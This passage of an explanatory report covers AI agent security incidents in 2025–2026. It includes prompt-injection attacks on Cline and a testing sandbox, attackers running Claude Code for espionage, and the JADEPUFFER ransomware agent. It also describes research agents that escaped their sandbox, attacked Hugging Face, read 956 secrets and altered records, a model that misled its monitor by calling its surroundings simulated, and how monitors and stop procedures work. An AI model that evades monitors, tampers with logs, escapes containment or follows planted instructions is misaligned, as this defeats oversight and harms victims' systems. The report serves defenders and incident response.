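Nx had frequent security audits, and its staff reviewed every proposed code change. But its build system had permission to write to the repository. GitHub had stopped granting this permission by default to new repositories in February 2023 but had not changed older ones. The build system could also read the publishing token, which worked outside the normal release process. Nx has since stopped using such tokens. The registry now checks that each release comes from Nx's own build process, and a person has to confirm it.

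The agents on the victims' computers could read whatever the developer could, and any program running under the developer's account could start them without their safeguards. Storing passwords in a protected place and using settings that a user cannot override would have made the agents less useful to the attackers.

The attack on Cline, a coding agent, involved prompt injection. Cline used a separate agent, based on Claude, to sort bug reports on GitHub. The security company Rescana traces the attack to planted text that manipulated this sorting agent and eventually let the attacker obtain a publishing token. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, someone used the token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7*, a security advisory, says that the only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw as well. Cline published a corrected version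 almost eight hours later. By then, people had downloaded the compromised version more than 4,000 times, according to ThreatCluster's *Cline CLI npm Package Compromised, Installs OpenClaw on Developer Machines*.

Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) stresses that the release delivered no malicious code, and OpenClaw is a legitimate program. But the victims had not asked for this agent, and the attacker could have chosen any other program, including a malicious one.

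The attack depended on a credential that allowed publishing and still worked after the job that exposed it was removed. *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw* reports that Cline had already removed the sorting agent but had not revoked the credential. When developers retire an agent, they should revoke every credential it could have reached.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a later attack on a company that supplies AI services and tests models automatically in a sandbox. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in the sandbox that caused it to reveal its credentials, including the company's production keys for several AI providers. Anthropic doesn't say how long the intruder had access. The attacker used the stolen keys to run further attacks, then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in about four days in an unsuccessful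 attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. If the sandbox had used separate keys with a small spending limit, the attacker could have done much less with them.

Some developers install the attacker's program themselves. Anthropic also found websites that offered cheap access to AI models and supplied fake versions of tools such as Claude Code. These programs stole the user's credentials and, after the user replaced them, stole the new ones too.

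### What Willison's and Meta's rules forbid

If filters can't stop every planted instruction, developers can still limit what an agent can do when it follows one. The best-known rule of this kind, from Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), is that an agent should never combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, a stranger can plant text that instructs it to find a secret and send it to them. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

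The rule excludes some popular uses of agents. An email assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the whole mailbox and writes replies breaks it. A research agent that browses the web with access to a company's files also breaks it, because a web request can carry data in its address. The rule also covers only data theft, so an agent without private data can comply with it and still follow a planted instruction to delete a project.

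Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, covers more kinds of harm. It lists three properties: processing untrustworthy input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent may have any two in one session. If a job needs all three, the agent's actions require human approval or another reliable check.

Much ordinary software maintenance needs all three properties. An agent that reads public bug reports, works on private code and submits changes would need supervision under Meta's rule, and people who approve many requests become bad at supervising. Willison also objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe, although an agent with only these two properties can do damage. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

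Neither rule came with an experiment measuring how many attacks it stops. Both are based on an argument about what an attacker needs, so the best available test is to apply them to real cases. The evaluation sandbox broke both rules, since it took in outsiders' text, held production keys and could send them out. The rules would have done little against the Nx packages, because the attackers were already running their own code on the victims' computers.

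The Cline attack shows how easily a developer could misapply the rules. According to Rescana, the attacker got from the sorting agent to the release process through temporary storage used by the build system. A developer who checked only the sorting agent's own permissions might have concluded that it couldn't reach anything sensitive. As with outbound access, a developer has to count everything the agent can reach indirectly.

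### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A stricter approach is to stop untrusted text from choosing actions at all. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that does this with two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a program that lists the steps. The other extracts information from the untrusted material but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks a set of rules before every action.

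Suppose a user asks an agent to copy the total from a supplier's latest invoice into a budget. The first model writes a program that finds the invoice, extracts the total, and enters it in the budget. If the invoice contains an instruction to email the customer list to someone, the agent doesn't send the email, because the program has no step for sending email and the model that reads the invoice can't add one. CaMeL protects the agent's choice of actions but doesn't check whether what the agent reads is true, so a false total in the invoice could still end up in the budget.

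With its security guarantees in place, an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks that includes planted instructions. An undefended agent completed 84%. The guarantees depend on the quality of the rules, which somebody has to write for each tool.

The loss of usefulness would probably be greater for a coding agent. An agent fixing a failing build has to read the error message to decide what to do next, and that message may contain text from a stranger's package. A program written in advance can't anticipate every error, and the protection is lost if the first model reads the message to revise its plan.

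Sorting bug reports suits this approach much better. The agent could return one of four labels, such as "bug" or "question", and ordinary software could attach it to the report. With no shell or other tools, an agent that followed a planted instruction could at worst choose the wrong label. Developers can also split a larger job between an agent that reads public material and one that holds credentials, but they have to restrict what passes between the two to data such as a version number that software has checked, because a paragraph of summary can carry a planted instruction to the second agent.

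### The espionage campaign of September 2025

These designs offer no protection against an attacker who operates the agent. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a few successful intrusions.

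The operators told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, so the agents doing them lacked the context of the whole attack. Most of the tools were standard security programs that anyone can download.

Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. If people spent the least time when Claude did and the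 most when Claude did, they accounted for 3–5% of the combined working time in these examples, which is less than their share of the whole campaign.

Claude's errors also hindered the operators, who had to check its results. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. For example, it reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

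Anthropic, whose model the attackers used, based its 80–90% estimate largely on the speed and volume of requests. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic did not name the victims. It is more convincing as evidence of how the attackers and agents divided the work than of how much the agents achieved, since the attackers seem to have failed to break into most of the targets.

### Criminals and states since then

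Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The table lists the report's main cyber cases and one that the security company Sysdig found and calls JADEPUFFER (Clark, 2026, *JADEPUFFER*).

| Who ran the agents | Scale | What the agents did | What people did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Ran phishing campaigns, and rebuilt malware whenever security products detected it | Chose each target and adjusted the workflows | Anthropic |
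| Chinese-speaking group, probably in Changsha | About 50 organisations | Looked for unknown software flaws around the clock, and collected public documents on a schedule | Built the system and took part in the intrusions | Anthropic |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion collective | In one case, login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours | Nearly all the work in that case | Set general goals and demanded payment | Anthropic |
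| One French-speaking activist | 42 political and related targets, with access to at least 14 | Surveyed targets, reviewed code and checked one another's findings | Directed the campaign and published stolen data | Anthropic |
| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in about four days | Tested and attacked web applications without supervision | Kept a file defining the scope for each target | Anthropic |
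| Unknown extortionist (JADEPUFFER) | One production database server, reached through another machine | Carried out the theft, encryption and ransom demand | Chose the victim and supplied the infrastructure and database login | Clark |

The agents have taken over more of the work since 2025, but people still choose the targets, review the results and decide how to make money from them. Autonomy mainly lets one person attack more victims at once. More autonomy has not always meant more harm, and Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

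Attackers also seem to have adapted to agents inventing results. The Chinese-speaking group told its agents to provide evidence for the flaws they reported. The Russian-speaking criminal's system retested each finding to confirm that it gave working access, and the activist had agents vet findings from different models. Automating these checks spares attackers from doing most of them by hand, so false findings are a weaker obstacle than they were in 2025.

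A person started the JADEPUFFER attack, although the press first described it as having no human oversight. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* quotes Clark, who leads threat research at Sysdig, as saying that a person "still set up and pointed the operation". Dmytro Sizov, writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA in July 2026, adds that someone had obtained the database login in an earlier break-in and given it to the agent. Once started, the agent went from a failed login to a working repair in 31 seconds, and Sysdig recorded more than 600 separate pieces of code.

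### When the attacker's agent goes wrong

There is very little public evidence of attackers losing control of their agents. Anthropic can read what its customers ask Claude to do, but its September report describes no agent that attacked a target its operator had not chosen. The closest case is JADEPUFFER, where the evidence is ambiguous.

The JADEPUFFER agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals. It displayed the encryption key once but did not save it or send it anywhere, so the extortionist had no key to give a victim who paid. The agent then deleted whole databases, writing in its code that it had already copied the data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of any copy. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note also appears as an example in Bitcoin's technical documentation, so the agent may have reproduced it from its training data. In that case, any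 ransom would have gone to a stranger. But the address belongs to an active account that has received about 46 bitcoin, and the extortionist may have supplied it.

Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions, so it is unclear whether the extortionist meant to keep the key. One who wanted payment presumably would have, but some extortionists destroy the data and lie about being able to restore it. Losing the key also looks more like poor work than like an agent acting outside its scope, as does Claude's invention of credentials in 2025.

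In another sign of weak control, Clark reports that the agent read and acted on text that had been placed on the target, in sessions weeks apart. He uses this as evidence that a language model was running the attack, but does not say what the agent did. The behavior suggests that attackers' agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which defenders might exploit with decoys. Defenders can't rely on this, because attackers can apply the same design rules as anyone else to protect their agents.

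The record may be thin because attackers have no reason to publish their failures. Victims see what an agent did but not what its operator wanted, and AI companies can't observe attackers who run open models on private machines. Attackers also have reason to keep their agents within limits, since a stray attack attracts attention and may expose the operation. The Russian-speaking criminal's scope files suggest that at least some attackers try to do so.

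An attacker's claims to a victim may therefore be false even when the attacker believes them. JADEPUFFER's victim could not have recovered the records by paying. A victim should ask for proof, such as one restored file, before relying on a promise to restore or delete data, and should keep backups so that recovery doesn't depend on the attacker.

### OpenAI's forecast of attacking groups

In its report on the July attack, OpenAI predicts that attackers will "refine and distill offensive agent collectives" and use them deliberately against organisations. It calls this a credible near-term threat and expects such attacks to be more sophisticated than the intrusion by its own agents.

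Part of the forecast had already come true. The Chinese-speaking group routinely had a lead agent divide up the work and assign it to many others, which shared stored targets and stolen credentials between sessions. The group also found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Free software now provides much of the structure needed to run such groups of agents. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how they coordinate agents and no longer by technical skill, though the study includes only people Anthropic caught.

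However, nobody has documented an attacker using anything like the 1,200 agents that organised themselves in July. Most of those agents ran on a research model that outsiders could not use, and their coordination often failed. The attackers in Anthropic's cyber cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable or Mythos, and Anthropic says none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. OpenAI also has an interest in presenting its accident as a sign of a wider change. The forecast is sound for groups of agents that an attacker directs, but more speculative for large groups that organise themselves, which an attacker would also find harder to control.

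Even the smaller groups change what a developer should expect, because attackers can now try systems that were once too obscure to be worth the work. The JADEPUFFER agent got in through known flaws, one from 2021, and a default key that had been public since 2020. Removing a forgotten test server from the internet is therefore more urgent than preparing for a new kind of attack.

Developers also have less time to respond. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. An attack that fast could start and finish overnight, before staff read an alert, so a service that detects a leaked token should be able to disable it without waiting for a person. Lists of known malware are also less useful, because the Russian-speaking group's agents kept changing their programs until security products no longer recognised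 them.

Developers should protect keys for AI services as carefully as other production credentials and keep them off servers that the public can reach. A thief can sell the keys or use them to run attacks that are billed to the owner and appear to come from the owner. One group used a stolen key for about three weeks. A limit of $20 a day would cap the bill for that period at about $420, but the attacks would still appear to be the owner's. The French-speaking activist infected one victim's backups so that restoring them would let the attacker back in. Developers should therefore keep some older backups and test them on an isolated machine before using them.

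OpenAI recommends that organisations use their own agents to attack their systems continuously, since a small configuration change can reopen a vulnerability that was fixed months earlier. A small company can get part of the benefit by repeating its pre-deployment checks after every change to its network or permissions. An agent that tests systems this way needs an enforced list of permitted targets, like any other agent.

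## Watching a running agent and stopping it

Permissions, caps and firewalls can all have gaps that the operator hasn't found, so somebody has to watch an agent while it runs and be able to stop it quickly. In the weeks before the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble three times, but each time the agents kept working or soon resumed.

### What each signal reveals

An operator can watch four things, and different systems record them.

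| What to watch | What records it | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | The firewall or gateway | Contact with unexpected machines, scanning and large transfers | The purpose of a connection, and messages hidden in ordinary requests to a permitted service |
| Account activity | Each service the agent logs in to | New accounts, new permissions and unusual logins | Misuse of rights the account is meant to have |
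| Commands and their results | The harness | What the agent tried, and in what order | What a program does after the agent has started it |
| Chain of thought | The harness, if the model's maker supplies it | Plans and doubts before the agent acts | Reasons the model does not write down |

AISI's alert in July came from network traffic, and OpenAI's on 19 July from account activity. No single event was enough to reveal the break-in at Hugging Face, which says it found the break-in by correlating several signals.

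The chain of thought can give the earliest warning, because the model writes it before acting. One of the July agents wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." A network log would have shown only requests to a permitted server. Separately, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of research agents, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 (2.4%). Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the review caught most of the cheating, because the model's misbehaviour still tends to appear in its reasoning.

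A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a monitor, which reads transcripts after a run ends, on three of its own incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. In the research model's run, the reasoning helped the monitor. It caught the run only because the model wrote about the harm it had noticed, and flagged nothing in the commands and results. A developer could run a monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate an alarm from either. This would roughly double the cost of monitoring and produce more false alarms.

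Wijk and colleagues found a similar weakness when they had GPT-5.6 Sol read the July transcripts. It often adopted the agent's viewpoint uncritically. In one case, an agent gave a malicious code change a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. Giving the monitor a list of what is within the agent's scope should help, because the monitor can then check each action against the list instead of relying on the agent's explanation. Anthropic now asks outside testers of its unreleased models to do this.

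Training can make the chain of thought less useful for monitoring, because a model penalised for what it writes there may learn to leave out its bad intentions and still act on them. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but found in early 2026 that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally used the chain of thought.

### Records the agent cannot change

An agent that can edit the record of its actions can mislead anyone who later reads it. Agents in the July 2026 case altered some of their records, but OpenAI and Wijk et al. differ on whether any of the changes reached the copies that reviewers read.

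A log on the agent's machine may help with fixing bugs, but it is poor evidence. The harness, the gateway and each service should send their entries directly to a separate system, using an account that can add entries but can't change or delete them. No credential on the agent's machine should give more access than that. OpenAI found that on 19 July agents read 956 secrets stored in its cloud, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents interfered with the tool, but an intruder with such credentials might be able to.

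Records from two independent systems are better than records from one, because a mismatch between them is a warning. If the harness records a command that lists some files while the gateway records a large upload from the same machine, either another program is running or the harness's record is wrong. To compare the two records, the operator needs the exact time of every entry and the name of the agent and job. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received had no times for individual actions, so they had to reconstruct them, and they had exact times for only 20 actions to check their method against.

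### Four warnings at OpenAI

In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting online without permission. OpenAI has not said which team it was or whether it could stop a run. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board, so the team probably lacked a clear rule about whom to tell. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit its categories for safety and security incidents. An agent that gets online without permission during training could seem to be a matter for researchers, because a model is misbehaving in training, or for security staff, because the access is unauthorised.

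The alert of 27 June reached on-call responders, who seem to have had the fullest view of anyone before the attack because they had seen both the agents' messages and their movement through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among the warning signs. The responders could have advised stopping the run but did not, and OpenAI does not give their reasons. They may have thought that scanning was normal in a hacking test. They also appear not to have known that agents had taken over the server the evening before and created two administrator accounts. Those accounts would have appeared in the server's list of users, but responders did not discover the takeover until eight days later.

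The outage of 4 July got a stronger response, perhaps because a broken server interrupts other people's work. Responders used their authority to take the server offline and rebuild it. But the leaders in charge did not have the history since May, which showed that agents had spent weeks looking for ways to get online and might well try again.

They also missed an early sign that the repair might not hold. At 12:56 UTC on 6 July, less than 12 hours after the rebuilt server came online, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. If those failures had raised an alarm, OpenAI would have had about 35 hours before agents got through.

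OpenAI reports no further alert until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. On 9 July its network controls blocked an agent's attempt to get online, but the block apparently raised no alarm either.

The alert of 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. Responders could stop the tests, but they didn't begin to until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read the 956 secrets, took over the machine running their container and gained control of the cluster. Responders first had to connect odd account activity with a particular test, and they lacked a tool that could quickly halt every run of one kind. OpenAI is now building one. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also fell on weekends. OpenAI does not say whether the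 timing slowed the response, but agents run at weekends, so developers need someone on duty then.

By 27 June, OpenAI's staff between them knew that agents were getting online, exchanging messages and moving through the network, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests seems to have known all of it. OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and in its summary, published the same day, that they should have. Stopping the tests would not have been enough without better isolation, because agents found a new way online within two days of the rebuild.

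### Three months without an alarm at Anthropic

Nothing raised an alarm at Anthropic. The earliest incident it disclosed in July dated from April, and it took about seven months to find an incident from January. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling often misses rare events. If six runs are harmful, a 1% sample has about a 6% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample has about a 47% chance.

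On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic reports that it found possible cases that day, stopped all its cyber tests, and the next day identified three incidents involving six runs. Anthropic therefore stopped testing on suspicion alone, which OpenAI's responders had not done on 27 June.

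US Representative Casar's office wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's response suggested its systems "would ever have caught these incidents on their own". The criticism is fair for the period before Anthropic's review, which the company began only because another company had disclosed an accident. Anthropic concedes that live monitoring would have helped it find the problem sooner.

The review missed the January incident because the AI agents searching for runs that had internet access overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first scan looked for signs of a connection, such as public internet addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%). Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding all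 four again is reassuring, but Anthropic already knew what they looked like, so the search could still have missed a different kind of incident.

A cheap first scan is necessary because close reading is expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credit to study roughly 1,300 transcripts and the message board, or about $300 per transcript. Those transcripts were unusually long, but reading all 141,006 at that price would cost more than $40 million.

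### Why most alarms are false

Six harmful runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A monitor that caught all six but wrongly flagged one harmless run in 1,000 would raise about 141 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be real. If each alarm took half an hour to investigate, staff would spend more than 70 hours finding six incidents, and they would come to expect new alarms to be false.

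Staff who expect false alarms may dismiss a true one. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes made this mistake when monitors flagged flawed training tasks, so the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

Long runs produce more false alarms if the monitor judges each action separately. A monitor that wrongly flags one action in 1,000 will raise at least one false alarm in about 86% of harmless runs with 2,000 actions. Operators can reduce false alarms by waiting for several flags in the same run, unless a single flag is very serious. This may be why Anthropic thinks its monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident even though it flagged about 1% of the actions.

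False alarms matter much less where misbehaviour is common. In AISI's 122 runs, ten of which went out of scope, the same monitor would have produced ten true alarms and probably no false ones. For work that risky, it makes sense to stop the run at every alarm.

A second monitor can remove most false alarms before they reach a person. If it rejects 95% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones, about seven false alarms and five or six true ones remain, so nearly half are real. This assumes that the two monitors make mistakes independently. Mythos 5's assurances that nothing was real might mislead both monitors if both read them, so the second should use different evidence, such as the gateway's log.

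An alarm's severity level determines how quickly somebody has to respond. It should depend on how much damage the action could do rather than on the monitor's confidence, which can be high even for something trivial. If an agent reads an unlisted public web page, the alarm can wait for a weekly review. If it uses a credential that its task doesn't name, somebody should look at it the same day. If it gains administrator rights, enters an outsider's system or changes a log, the harness should pause the job and call someone at once. If one in ten of the 141 false alarms is rated this severe, staff get about 14 unnecessary urgent calls instead of 141.

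An operator can leave a decoy credential where an agent might find it, and the service raises an alarm if anyone tries to use it. Decoys produce very few false alarms because no task needs the credential. OpenAI is adding tripwires based on deception to its research systems. A decoy can only catch an agent that finds it, so operators still need other monitoring.

### OpenAI's new rules

In June, OpenAI's responders let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but the company's new rules require them to have a good reason to let a test continue. Its monitors examine agents' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams can't confirm within 30 minutes of the page that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects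 them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. It eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown.

A one-hour limit would have helped on 19 July. If responders had paused the tests by 13:03, agents would probably not have read the 956 secrets at 14:43 or taken over the host machine at 15:59. But an hour is far too long for an agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. Only restricting the agent's permissions or automatically blocking the action can prevent that. Anthropic has built an automatic block for its own tests. When a classifier detects an attempt to escape the test environment or an unexpected internet connection, it blocks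 the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

How well the rule works depends on what responders count as a false alarm. On 27 June they might have dismissed the alert within minutes, because the scanning did come from a hacking test. They have to ask whether the agent had permission to access the machines it was scanning.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weak evidence that they would catch the next incident. OpenAI improved its monitoring for the kinds of behaviour seen in July during its investigation, so the test probably favoured the monitors. The company has not said how many false alarms they raise on ordinary runs, and a monitor that raised false alarms every night would also have paged staff before the breach. Staff might not have stopped the agents even after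 a timely page, since the June alert did not lead to a stop. A page more than a day before the 11 July breach could also still have come after agents took over an application belonging to one of Modal's customers on 9 July.

Anthropic's test on the Mythos 5 run also relied on hindsight, but it is more informative because the monitor failed even on a known incident. OpenAI could get better evidence by having one team stage incidents that the monitor's designers haven't seen and hide them among ordinary runs. It could then count the monitor's misses and false alarms.

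### The stop procedure

The operator should write the stop procedure before the first job, because the order of the steps matters and is hard to work out in an emergency.

The operator should start by halting the runs, so that the agent can't react to the later steps. If the agent is still running when its password stops working, it may look for another one. The halt has to cover the harness, every program the agent has started and any jobs waiting to begin. If that will take more than a minute or so, the operator should block the network first.

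OpenAI took several days to find everything it needed to halt. It began stopping the tests on 19 July and reported by 23 July that all work with the research model's family had ended, but on 29 July it found one more version, which was little used, and shut it down. An up-to-date list of running agents, with the machine and accounts each one uses, would make this search faster.

Next, the operator revokes the agent's credentials and any others it could have read or created. The operator then cuts the network to contain any programs that the halt missed. The block should also cover incoming connections, because on 19 July agents created public entry points that may have exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI responded by first blocking all outgoing connections from its research workloads, and later removed the package server from that environment.

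The operator should preserve evidence before cleaning up, because deleting the machine destroys the files and running programs on it. OpenAI used files it had preserved from an outside account to connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack.

The last step is to look for what the agent left behind, such as accounts, scheduled tasks, changed settings and messages for other agents. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of agent-created containers, disabled 311 repositories used for messages, and began to rebuild the whole cluster. Rebuilding from a clean copy is safer than removing items one by one, because responders can miss items they don't think to look for.

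A small company that runs one agent on a rented virtual machine could use this version.

| Step | What to do | How to check that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the runs | Stop the harness, cancel waiting jobs and pause the machine from the cloud provider's control panel | The provider shows the machine as paused, and no new job starts |
| Revoke credentials | Disable the agent's account on every service, and replace any other credential it could have reached | A login with each old credential fails |
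| Cut the network | Block all traffic to and from the machine at the provider's firewall | The firewall's settings show no exceptions |
| Preserve evidence | Copy the machine's disk and, if possible, its memory, then export the logs from the harness, gateway and services | Someone can open the copies on an isolated machine |
| Look for leftovers | Compare accounts, scheduled tasks, settings and code with a copy from before the job | Every difference has an explanation |

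Whoever approves a restart needs to know why the agent went out of scope as well as what it broke. OpenAI's leaders did not know this when testing resumed in July, and the company now plans to specify who can approve a restart. A small company should wait to restart an agent until it can explain the agent's first out-of-scope action, and then have a person watch the entire next run.

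## Telling those affected, investigating and answering in law

Stopping an agent ends the intrusion, but the owner of the affected system still has to find out which accounts the agent used, what it copied and whether it left anything behind. The operator often has the best record of this, so it owes the owner prompt notice and a usable description of what the agent did, even where no law requires them. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, warns that operators may not read their records until an outside event prompts them to, as happened with Anthropic's tests.

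### How quickly three operators gave notice

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each gave notice within about a week of discovering their incidents, but some of the agents' actions had gone unreported for much longer than others.

| Operator and recipient | From discovery to notice | From first known act to notice | Whether those affected had noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to Hugging Face | One day (19–20 July) | Nine days after the break-in | Yes, Hugging Face had stopped the attack and announced it |
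| Anthropic to three organisations | Three days (24–27 July) | Three to four months in the earliest case | No, at the two it managed to reach |
| AISI to GitHub | At most seven days (28 July–4 August) | At most ten days | Partly, since a maintainer had refused the agent's code |

The AISI figures are upper limits, because AISI reports only that it told GitHub before publishing, and Cyber Daily's *Oh no, not again* (2026) dates the publication to 4 August. OpenAI's figure of one day makes it look faster than it was, because its staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier.

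The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* instead describes an internal alert on 19 July and a call to Hugging Face the next day. The accounts agree only if Hugging Face's announcement of the attack on 16 July counts as informing OpenAI.

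Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. Lowenstein Sandler is therefore wrong to include Hugging Face when it writes that the affected companies in both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases failed to identify the activity themselves. But Hugging Face didn't know who was attacking it, so even a victim with good monitoring needs the operator to come forward.

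The Record points out that OpenAI's first announcement did not say what data the agents had accessed, how long they had access, or which software was vulnerable. It was reasonable to withhold the software's name while its maker prepared a fix, but without the other two details outsiders could not judge the damage. A week later, OpenAI added that agents had used four accounts on other services during the attack, and promised to keep notifying service owners directly. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had contacted. Anthropic gave PyPI technical details to help it recognise the activity.

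### The first week

These cases suggest a timetable for a small company whose agent has entered a stranger's system.

| When | What to do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| First hours | Follow the stop procedure, and write down when and how somebody first noticed | Legal deadlines may run from that moment |
| Day 1 | Tell the system's owner the times, network addresses and accounts involved, and give the name of someone to call | OpenAI and Hugging Face confirmed the link by comparing stolen credentials |
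| Day 1 | Tell any platform where the agent published or stored something, and save a copy before asking for its removal | Mythos 5's package ran on 15 systems in about an hour |
| Day 2 | List any data the agent copied, lock the copies away, and agree with the owner when to delete them | The copies are evidence, but they may also contain personal data |
| Day 2 | Call a lawyer and the insurer, and check the deadlines in contracts and data-breach laws | Some deadlines are only 72 hours |
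| Days 3–5 | Search earlier runs for the same behaviour | Anthropic's first search missed an incident |
| Day 7 | Send the owner a fuller account, and publish one if the agent may have affected people the company can't identify | OpenAI had to correct its first description of the research model |

The fuller account should cover the agent's instructions, tools, credentials, outside contacts and approvals, and anything it left behind. Lowenstein Sandler advises organisations to check now whether their logs would let them reconstruct all of this.

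A warning from a stranger can look like a scam, so the operator should use the owner's published address for security reports and avoid sending attachments. If nobody answers, the owner's hosting company or the national cyber security agency may be able to pass the message on. A lawyer may want to check the wording, but that shouldn't delay the warning for days while stolen credentials still work.

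### What the hacking laws forbid

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Prosecutors can bring charges under it and victims can sue, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). The offence closest to the 2026 cases is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The Act covers nearly any computer connected to the internet.

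The classic case on intent is *United States v. Morris* (1991), which concerned the 1988 worm. At the time, the statute punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and caused a loss by preventing others from using them. Morris argued that the government had to prove he meant to cause the loss. The Second Circuit held that it had to prove only that he intended the access.

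Morris also argued that he had only exceeded the access he already had. The court rejected this because his worm misused mail and user-lookup programs and guessed passwords to enter computers where he had no account. Under this ruling, someone who deliberately breaks in can't escape liability by arguing that the damage was accidental.

Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence by making a computer do something in order to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. A more serious offence covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer, but they too must know that their act is unauthorised. An operator who wrongly believes that an agent can't leave its sandbox lacks that knowledge. Mishcon de Reya, a UK law firm, sees a potential gap in the law here and asks when negligently or recklessly releasing a harmful system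 should be an offence.

### An act that nobody planned

Schneier asked in August why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the CFAA, and how the July attack differed from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. The main legal difference is that Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI tried to keep its agents off the internet. Under *Morris*, prosecutors don't have to prove that a defendant intended to cause damage, but they still have to prove that the defendant intended the access.

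The blogger seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, concludes that there is nobody to charge, because even the versions of the offence that cover reckless or accidental damage require intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI intended any. According to seldo, the legal news site Above the Law avoids this problem by attributing the intent to the models, since they were trying to get into Hugging Face. Seldo objects that this treats an agent as a person. The objection is sound, because a court can't fine or imprison a model, and a model's purpose doesn't show what its operator wanted. More broadly, according to Just Security, criminal law assumes a responsible human and holds people liable for helping with a crime only if they took part deliberately.

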